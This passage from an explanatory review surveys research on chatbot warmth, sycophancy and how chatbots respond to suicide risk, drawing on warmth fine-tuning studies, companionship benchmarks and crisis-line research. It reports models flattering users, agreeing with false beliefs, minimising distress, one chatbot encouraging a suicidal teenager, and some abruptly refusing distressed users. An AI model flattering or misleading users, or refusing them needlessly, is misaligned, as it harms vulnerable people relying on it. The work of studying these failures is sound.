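| Li, Liang and colleagues | Three levels of empathy | 13 users of an exercise coach | Six weeks | – | – | Larger rise in steps with more empathy |
| MIT's exercise adviser (early 2000s) | Friendly, businesslike or no adviser | 101 adults | 30 days | – | Stronger bond, more sentimental farewells | No more exercise with the friendly version |
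| de Gennaro and colleagues | Sympathetic chatbot or plain form | 128 people after mild social exclusion | One session | Better with the chatbot (d = 0.37) | – | – |
| Li, Folk and colleagues | Supportive chatbot, fellow student or journal | 296 new students | Two weeks | – | – | Loneliness fell only with a fellow student |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | Chatbot or questionnaires only | Adults after a breakup | One session, main follow-up at seven days | Less distress with the chatbot | – | – |

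## Tests of whether warm models are less accurate

When Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot more relationship-seeking, it also agreed with users' mistaken views more often. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth in their writing. Language models learn from human writing, so a model that learns to sound kind might learn to soften the truth too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training five models to sound warmer and counting how many more questions each got wrong.

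### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers used fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. For the examples, they picked 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users donated. The selection was balanced across factual, technical, creative and other requests. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to be warmer while keeping the facts unchanged.

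An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for the rewrites. The rewrites had to show empathy, reassure users and validate their feelings, but also use an informal style, "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend". They therefore combined the understanding in the warm reply about the silent sister with some of the familiarity in the relationship-seeking reply.

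All five models date from 2024: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained versions sounded warmer. The team then put the same questions to the original and warm versions, using four tests with checkable answers:

| Test | Subject | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |
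| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as everyday queries | 8.6 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, the team estimated that the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, or about one more wrong answer in every 13 questions. Some of these mistakes could be dangerous. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

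### Sad users and mistaken users

People in distress rarely send a quiz question on its own, so Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the tests with a sentence about the user added to each question. When the sentence expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When it expressed deference towards the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

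To measure sycophancy, the team had the user suggest a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models also made more mistakes when this happened, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. The gap was 12.1 points when the user expressed both a wrong belief and an emotion. In the team's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

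The woman whose sister has gone silent is in a similar position, because she is sad and has stated a belief that may well be wrong. But there is no answer key for whether her sister hates her, so these tests can only suggest how a warm model would respond to her message.

### Why the abstract gives larger numbers

Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but they do not show how they calculated that range, and none of the averages above exceeds 12.1. The range probably describes individual models under their worst conditions, because the chart that shows each model separately uses a scale that extends to losses of about 25 points for Qwen and only about 6 for GPT-4o. The 7.4-point average is therefore a better guide to the usual effect of warmth training. GPT-4o, the only one of the five models behind a mass-market chatbot, seems to have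 lost less accuracy than the 10-to-30-point range implies.

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) changed the claim again in the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, writing that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model makes 20 mistakes in 100 questions, 30 per cent more would be 26 mistakes, but 30 percentage points more would be 50. The average relative increase in the study was about 60%, because the original models made few mistakes on some of the tests.

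### Did warmth cause the errors?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

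The team also trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. If fine-tuning alone had made the warm models less accurate, the cold models should have become less accurate too. But the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth. For instance, a concise reply has less room for hedging.

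Instructing a model in writing to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than retraining it to be warm. The instruction could still lower accuracy when the user stated a wrong belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

The results for the cold models are the best evidence so far for a cooler tone. A user who asks a factual question while upset may get a more accurate answer from a cooler model, which could prevent harm if the question is medical. But Ibrahim and colleagues scored the cold models on factual accuracy and didn't measure whether the answers helped users. A cold model could answer every medical question correctly and still make a user feel so rebuffed that they don't mention an important symptom.

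The training for warmth was also indiscriminate, adding comfort to replies about computer code as well as grief. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a model were warm only when someone needed it.

### A rebuttal from October 2026

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argued that the training data did most of the damage. They assembled 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues used, and trained three small models on three versions of them. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies. Another had warm rewrites, and the last had rewrites in a tone matched to the topic. Averaged across the three models, the results were:

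| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (% correct) | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| MedQA (% correct) | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Empathy score on mental-health questions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm rewrites, but only the warm rewrites made the models more empathetic. On these figures, warmth itself barely reduced accuracy. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long, rambling conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

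That explanation doesn't fit the cold models, which learned from the same kind of conversation and stayed accurate. Model size may explain the difference. All three models that Shi and colleagues tested had about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the smallest model in the earlier study was the only one that lost general knowledge. The original replies may also have contributed. They came from a much older version of ChatGPT, so newer models that imitated them could have picked up its mistakes, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten the cold replies.

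The rebuttal is also weaker on sycophancy than on accuracy. On the test that Shi and colleagues used, the three models gave the sycophantic answer 94% to 96% of the time before any training, so warmth could raise that rate only slightly. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 7.4-point rise was due to warmth, but the finding that warm models give in more easily to mistaken users still stands.

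Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to factual questions. On a test of medical reasoning, the original Llama model fell from 43% correct to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. The version trained to be warm fell from 53% to 49%. Someone who sounds desperate while asking about a medicine may need a crisis line, but they still need an answer to their question.

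### Flattery in personal advice

Most people who confide in a chatbot want advice about their lives, which seldom has a single correct answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used other people's judgement as the standard. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

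Cheng and colleagues took some of their test messages from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, illegal acts, self-harm and other harmful behaviour.

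The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to find out how this affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who had a sycophantic chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical advice.

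The harm comes from leaving out the other person's point of view, which sycophantic replies were less likely to mention. A reply that endorsed ending the relationship with the silent sister would probably not mention that she might be ill, busy or hurt.

Another experiment, with 804 people, varied tone and sycophancy separately. Participants imagined that they were in one of four disputes and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised how right they felt by about two points on the seven-point scale. Tone had no significant effect on how right they felt or on how willing they were to make amends, although the experiment could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point.

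This result is compatible with that of Ibrahim and colleagues. Training a model to be warm can make it agree with users more often, but once it has agreed, a neutral tone does little to protect them. Making a chatbot less warm would therefore prevent this harm only to the extent that it also changed the advice. A rule against endorsing one side of a dispute after hearing only one person's account would address the problem more directly.

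In the remaining experiment, participants who were told that an AI had written a reply trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement about as much. The reminders that New York and California require, which tell users they are talking to an AI, may therefore reduce trust in a chatbot without making its flattery less persuasive.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, so their experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. They found that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. A chatbot that declined to take a view might therefore have some of the same effect as one that agreed.

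Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Training a model on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward agreement, a risk even for a company that never set out to make its chatbot warmer. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic.

### Reducing agreement while keeping empathy

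A developer could tell a model to stick to the facts. *FIGS* (2026) tested this instruction on eight recent models, including Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, using 390 conversations in which a good reply had to resist the user and 110 in which the user deserved validation.

With no special instruction, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Seven of the eight withheld deserved validation in 5.5% of cases or fewer. The exception was Grok 4.6, which was sycophantic least often and failed to validate 26.4% of the users who deserved it. An instruction to be factual made every model less sycophantic. But when the researchers scored all 500 conversations for missing validation, seven of the eight models did significantly worse than before, and about half of the new failures were severe.

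For the woman whose sister has been silent for three weeks, the factual instruction might stop the chatbot from agreeing that she is hated, but it might also stop the chatbot from telling her that such a silence would hurt anyone.

In the same tests, 94% of the sycophantic failures identified came after the model's first reply. Studies of single replies, such as the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how much a model gives in when a user keeps pressing.

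Other researchers have tried to separate warmth from agreement during training, with some success. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. They made the tone direct for mathematics and law, firm for mistaken opinions, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on this set reduced accuracy much less than training on ShareGPT did. For Llama, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but about nine in ten still gave in to it. The same training also lowered Llama's score on a coding test by 11 points.

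The models usually sounded more empathetic when they were warm on every subject than when they matched their tone to the subject. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues also rewarded a model directly for empathy. Its empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty got worse, apparently because the reward counted only empathy.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four models on conversations in which a disagreeable user receives a warm, calming reply. The models stayed warm and complied with fewer harmful requests than models given ordinary warmth training. The study tested refusal rather than honesty with a sad or mistaken user, but the models did learn from examples in which warmth and resistance occur together.

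Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, training models on "warm but honest" disagreement such as the replies of skilled therapists. One example is the therapist who asked whether the thought diary was silly or the thoughts in it were. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether such training can preserve both warmth and honesty. It seems possible, because the link between the two varies so much from model to model. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters, but one of the other four was clearly less sycophantic.

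### A cooler model that made fewer referrals

Accuracy and agreement are only part of protecting a vulnerable user. A chatbot can also acknowledge its limits and encourage the user to talk to someone. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, designed a test of these behaviors. From Reddit posts about AI companionship, they identified 31 recurring themes, such as grief, loneliness and love, and used language models to write 368 messages based on those themes.

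Another language model then labelled each reply. Four labels cover behaviour that reinforces companionship: sycophancy, human-like expressions, encouraging the user to keep talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four cover boundaries, such as recommending human support or saying that the chatbot can't replace a professional. The models set boundaries less often as users became more vulnerable, but did so readily when a user merely claimed that the AI was growing or learning.

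OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users complained that it felt colder than its predecessors. Kaffee's team gave it the same test. According to a column that month in the Taipei Times, GPT-5 recommended talking to a person about half as often as OpenAI's earlier o3 model when users disclosed vulnerabilities. When the testers wrote that they felt overwhelmed and needed ChatGPT to listen, it gave 710 words of advice but didn't suggest that they talk to anyone or mention that it wasn't a therapist.

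So a model can lose its friendly manner without becoming more protective. The comparison is informal, since the coldness was an impression shared by users and the columnist, and the test didn't measure it. Hugging Face's *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* provides fuller figures for smaller versions of the OpenAI models and for models from other companies. It gives the percentage of replies that reinforce companionship, so a lower score is better:

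| Model | When users disclose struggles | Average over four kinds of message |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 53.6 | 74.6 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 91.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-3 | 96.4 | 95.2 |

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, conference presentation, 2026) reported that GPT-5-mini set stronger boundaries than o4-mini, even though users called GPT-5-mini colder. However, the two models' leaderboard averages are almost identical, and GPT-5-mini scores about 10 points worse when users disclose struggles, which is where boundaries matter most.

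A model that sets one kind of boundary may not set another. Claude Sonnet was the model most likely to insist that it wasn't a person when users treated it as a friend or partner, but it set few boundaries when they disclosed personal struggles. It tended to offer validation instead, as in "It's completely okay to not be okay right now."

Whether that reply is a failure depends on what one thinks a chatbot should do. INTIMA counts validation "without appropriate nuance" as sycophancy, and follow-up questions beyond what the user needs as attempts to prolong the conversation. The warm reply about the silent sister validates her sleeplessness and ends with a question, so a strict judge could mark it down twice. A high score may therefore reflect some ordinary empathy as well as behaviour that encourages dependence.

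The labels also depended on one judging model, which scored one reply to each message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the same measures with a panel of three judges, and all three chose different labels in about 1.6% of cases. Agreement between judges makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show whether validating a struggling user should count against a model.

The August result also applies to a version of GPT-5 that users no longer have. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards real-world support, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts.

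## How chatbots respond to signs of suicide risk

Companies and lawmakers restrict chatbots most tightly when a user mentions suicide. A bad reply could contribute to a death, so a company may prefer its chatbot to say as little as possible. Whether this protects the user depends on which failures it prevents.

Suppose the woman whose sister has gone silent adds that her family would be better off without her. She hasn't mentioned suicide, but a trained helper would treat the remark as a possible sign of it. A chatbot that returned to the sister's silence would miss the risk, and one that praised her for putting her family first would be agreeing with something harmful. In a cold referral, the chatbot gives her only a crisis line number. In a warm referral, it responds to what she said, asks directly whether she is thinking of suicide, gives her the number, and continues the conversation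 while she decides whether to use it.

A less empathic chatbot might be less likely to agree with a distressed user. But there is no obvious reason it would notice suicide risk more often, and any referral it made would probably be cold.

### Fewer invitations to keep talking

Clinical guidance favours talking openly about suicide. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that asking about suicide doesn't put the idea into people's heads and may reduce suicidal thinking. They tested whether a language model stays open to conversation as signs of risk accumulate.

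The model was OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025. Forty-three American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client made seven statements, in an order that varied between clients, and each statement introduced one risk factor, such as hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression or a past suicide attempt. The therapists put the statements into their own words and marked whether each of 829 replies named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific service and invited the client to keep talking.

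Only 14% of the replies contained such an invitation, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the disclosure was the client's first statement and 0.8% if it was the seventh. Explicit mentions of the risk became more common over the same seven turns. Nearly every reply still expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, so a test for kind wording alone would have missed the change.

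Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal and think users could experience it as stigma. However, each turn added one risk factor, so the design can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of conversation length. The model might also have issued fewer invitations late in a conversation that involved no risk. Only one therapist rated each reply. OLMo was roughly level with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A missing invitation is also much milder than a refusal, because the client could still have sent another message.

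### Refusal as a possible harm

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a chatbot's sudden refusal can itself harm someone in distress, an effect they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". In their account, a user confides in a chatbot and comes to feel safe with it. A safety rule then replaces the conversation with a scripted disclaimer, often when the user most needs support. The user feels rejected or ashamed and may become less willing to confide in anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without any transition, which professional ethics forbids as abandonment.

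This harm is still an untested hypothesis. Ni and Yang rely on theories of attachment and therapy and on users' accounts, including a social media post by someone whose conversation about trauma had set off an automated warning. These accounts show that refusals upset some people, but not how often this happens or whether those users ended up worse off than if the chatbot had continued. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot, which makes the hypothesis more plausible, but those participants weren't in crisis.

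Ni and Yang propose replacing the sudden stop with a ten-step process, the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot explains its safety rules before any crisis arises. When it detects risk, it slows the conversation down, validates the user's feelings and says in plain language that a rule may limit discussion of the topic. It then offers two to four options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a trusted person or a call to a helpline, and asks what would make reaching out easier. In the remaining steps, it acknowledges the strength of the user's feelings and explains that the limit comes from its design, not from anything the user did. It then plans the next step with the user, checks that the plan suits them and makes clear that they can return.

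Much of this resembles a warm referral, but no trial has compared it with an ordinary refusal. A helpline first appears at the fifth step, which seems late for someone who intends to attempt suicide that night. Some of the suggested wording is also relationship-seeking. "Safe for both of us" implies that the chatbot could also be harmed, and "When you come back, we can keep building" could encourage dependence.

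*Beyond Simulations* repeats an earlier test of 30 questions about suicide, six of which clinicians had rated as very high risk. GPT-5 never answered those six directly, and GPT-5.2 answered them directly in about 0.2% of attempts. A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information and still keep talking with the person, for example by asking why they want to know. Anyone evaluating a safety rule should therefore record separately what the chatbot withheld and whether it continued the conversation.

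### Missed risk in a kind voice

The largest simulation of psychological harm suggests that bare refusals make up a small share of bad replies. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases covering addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They varied the age, gender and income of the people involved to produce 2,160 scenarios, then ran each one on four models. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each reply made the situation better or worse.

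It classed 37% of the replies as making things worse. The results for suicide were better than average but varied greatly between models. GPT-5 improved things in 92% of its replies, while Euryale, a model people often use for companionship and role-play, made things worse in 59%.

The researchers sorted the 51,693 harmful replies into categories. The largest, at 35%, was replies that minimised the user's distress. In one suicide scenario, a user describes putting personal papers in order for a niece. Google's Gemma 3 replies that this is practical and brave, and that it is all right to feel a little sad. The reply is gentle and validating, but it misses that putting one's affairs in order can be a warning sign of suicide.

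Repeated statements such as "I can't help with that" made up 810 (1.6%) of the harmful replies, nearly all from Llama 4 Maverick. That count understates how often the models refused, because the judge rated at least one bare refusal as neutral.

The simulation has other weaknesses. GPT-5 generated all the users' messages in advance, so the simulated person deteriorated however good the replies were. The judge was given a description of the scenario and its expected outcome, but not the preceding conversation. It was also instructed to count redirection to professional help as an improvement, so it may have scored a cold referral as highly as a warm one.

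Companion chatbots also did badly in a test with simulated teenagers. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, presented 25 popular chatbots with three cases: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians who didn't know which chatbot had produced each transcript then rated all 75 conversations:

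| Conversations in which the chatbot | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Received the top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Received the top rating for appropriateness | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised the need for more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The general assistants were both more empathetic and more protective than the companions, so designing a chatbot to seem close to the user evidently doesn't guarantee empathy in a crisis. According to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, one chatbot told the suicidal teenager to go ahead and said it had no interest in their life. Requiring that chatbot to be less relationship-seeking wouldn't necessarily have prevented such a reply, but a rule against encouraging suicide would address it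 directly.

Brewster and colleagues had one conversation per chatbot for each case, so the percentages describe groups of chatbots and are weak evidence about any single one. They also finished their analysis in July 2025, before several major updates.

### Newer models support users but explore risk unevenly

Tests from 2026 suggest that leading models now handle explicit statements about suicide fairly well. In May, the company Mpathic published a benchmark based on 300 conversations about suicide, role-played by clinicians and each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the six models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but had more trouble when the signs were indirect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The quality of advice tended to decline as conversations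 went on. Mpathic has a commercial interest in the problem because the leading developers pay it for advice on such conversations.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tested 33 models with different instructions and settings, making 125 combinations in all. Each combination responded to the same 200 simulated people, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Some of these people showed no risk. The conversations lasted up to 20 turns, so the danger could emerge gradually.

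Nearly all the models did well on supportive conversation. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring the risk, which means finding out what the person is thinking and what might protect them, was 79.9, with scores ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. The weaker models' main problem was therefore that they didn't ask about these things, which a cooler tone wouldn't fix. Instructions written for therapeutic conversations helped some of them, while extra reasoning made no difference on average.

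GPT-4o played the simulated people and did the scoring. Its scores matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, which is good evidence that it applied their standard. The evidence that the simulated people were realistic is weaker, because Vowels and colleagues could compare the simulated conversations only with real ones involving people who were not at risk.

Pairs of the clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. A chatbot meant to change its behaviour at a particular level of risk therefore has to make a judgement on which trained people often differ.

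### When the user declines help

Most tests of crisis replies, and most laws, focus on whether the chatbot offers a referral. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens after the referral in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 current chatbots. The simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

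The chatbots recommended help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, almost always naming a specific service. About 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. The chatbots differed widely after the user first refused help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one.

In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for the United States and Britain. When the user said they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned outside help. This reply is warm and doesn't abandon the user, but it may suggest that the chatbot can replace the crisis lines it had just recommended.

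Across the 17 chatbots, the sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals. Most of these newer chatbots readily invite users to keep talking, which OLMo seldom did, but they may stop directing users to anyone else.

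Repeatedly referring users to outside help doesn't guarantee good care, however. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as persistent with referrals and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely recommended outside help.

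Few of the chatbots asked why the user had said no. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was getting in the way. A warm referral would include that question, because the user might be afraid of the police, unable to speak privately or unhappy with an earlier call, and each problem calls for a different suggestion.

Nepal and colleagues' measure of persistence may underrate chatbots that pause to listen before making another referral. The refusal stage ended at the first reply without a referral, so such a pause would count as giving up. About half of the conversations did include another referral after the change of subject, and the odds of one were ten times as high when the user had disclosed an intention to act as when they had disclosed only a wish to be dead.

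The newer version persisted less in all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot. They don't know why, or how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that companies may add to their apps.

### What helps people who call a crisis line

Crisis lines are the nearest human comparison because the helper is a stranger with one conversation to keep someone safe. In research published in 2007, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 helplines and analysed 1,431 crisis calls. Calls went better when helpers showed empathy and respect, were supportive, established good contact with callers and worked with them on the problem. Active listening, which uses techniques such as reflecting what the caller has said, was not significantly related to better outcomes.

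This result resembles the psychotherapy finding that empathy predicts outcomes but the number of reflections does not. It has the same weakness, because cooperative callers make it easier for helpers to be respectful and solve problems.

An earlier study, Mishara and Daigle's *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, found more benefit from listening. They classified what 110 volunteers said during 617 calls. Although the volunteers were fairly directive overall, callers' depression fell more often when a larger share of the responses followed Carl Rogers' non-directive approach. So respect and joint problem-solving have somewhat better support than reflective listening, but the studies don't justify removing reflections, and a mixture may work best.

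In *Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (2013), Gould, Cross and colleagues studied a course for crisis counsellors at 17 centres in the United States. They randomly assigned when each centre received the training. Observers monitored 1,507 calls from suicidal people. When the callers had spoken with trained counsellors, their depression, suicidal feelings and sense of being overwhelmed were more likely to have eased before they hung up, and their hope was more likely to have grown.

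*ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary from the suicide-prevention organisation SPRC, reports that the trained counsellors were no more likely than the others to show empathy, validate the caller or establish rapport. The better results were associated with longer calls and with discussion of reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying and friends or relatives who could help. Callers can evidently benefit from a more skilful conversation without hearing more empathic statements. The trial doesn't show that they would do as well with a counsellor who showed little empathy, because neither group was told to hold back empathy.

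The length of the calls also matters for chatbot design. A chatbot loses marks on INTIMA, the test of companionship behaviour, for prolonging a conversation beyond what the user needs, but for someone at risk of suicide, a longer conversation may be part of the help.

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of about 13 days after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, but 41% had had suicidal thoughts since. The table shows how the odds of two outcomes varied with callers' reports about the counsellor. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

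| What the caller reported | Suicidal thoughts since the call (odds ratio) | Call helped "a lot" rather than "a little" (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with the counsellor, per point on a 4-point scale | 0.76 | 2.09 |
| Joint problem-solving, per point on an 8-point scale | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Work on safety, per point on an 8-point scale | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| A referral for mental health treatment, compared with none | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) |

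Connection looks most important only because its scale has fewer points. If each point on a scale has the same effect, moving from the bottom to the top is associated with 56% lower odds of further suicidal thoughts for connection and 62% for joint problem-solving. The study therefore gives no reason to favour either. Callers who felt better may also have remembered their counsellors more kindly. Most callers rated connection close to the maximum, so the study contains little information about cold counsellors.

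Referral was not significantly related to any outcome. These callers had already reached a person and were being referred for further treatment, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot's referral to 988 is useless. But a referral doesn't ensure that someone receives care. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2014), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, found that about half of the callers given mental health referrals later used mental health care.

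*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) analysed 491 calls in which the helper believed that the caller was at imminent risk. Helpers worked with callers to keep them safe on 76.4% of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6%. A chatbot usually can't send emergency services as a last resort, so it is more important that it keeps the person engaged and puts them in touch with a human.

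Crisis lines aren't a perfect standard either. In Mishara's monitoring study, helpers did not ask 723 of the 1,431 callers about suicide (Joiner, 2007). *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* adds that suicidal urgency fell in only 16% of that study's users, stayed the same in 76% and apparently rose in 8%. Few studies of crisis lines have a proper control group, because researchers can't ethically deny help to suicidal callers. A chatbot could match an average crisis call on some measures and still leave most users at the same risk as before.

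### Whether liability leads companies to refuse

Even if warm referral is better than refusal, Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that the law discourages companies from building it. In their view, recent laws assume that chatbot providers can prevent suicide, but no provider can always do so. When a user dies, any earlier conversation could become grounds for a legal claim, so the easiest defence is to send the 988 number at any sign of distress or end the conversation. They argue that companies would also invest less in detecting risk, for fear that new features would create new liability.

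Miers and Yeh note that social media companies responded to regulatory pressure by restricting discussions of suicide, sometimes hiding posts that might have helped. They add that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear someone will send the police. They want lawmakers to fund better systems and to consider protecting chatbot developers from liability, much as Section 230 protects American websites from liability for their users' posts.

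In a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports deserve attention, but they are weak evidence that chatbots save lives because the survey had no comparison group and couldn't include anyone who had died.

Supporters of stricter duties can reply that companies have often acted only under pressure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that Character.AI, a companion platform, added suicide-prevention features after a lawsuit, and describe safety improvements across the industry as reactions to documented harm. Axios reports that lawsuits and regulators are pushing developers to prove that their chatbots are safe. Brewster and colleagues, who found that only 7 of 15 companion platforms had a content policy on self-harm, call for regulators to require safeguards. On this view, a liability shield would remove the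 pressure from the companies that have done the least.

The tests of current chatbots support parts of both arguments. Miers and Yeh predicted automatic referrals, and in Nepal and colleagues' test nearly every chatbot gave one immediately, even when the user had expressed only a passive wish to be dead. But most of the chatbots kept talking, so those models had not retreated from conversation as feared. The chatbots were most alike in referring users to a crisis service, which California requires, and differed most in behaviour that the law does not specify. This suggests that chatbots' behaviour depends on what the law requires as well as on the threat of a lawsuit, though companies may have had other reasons to add referrals.

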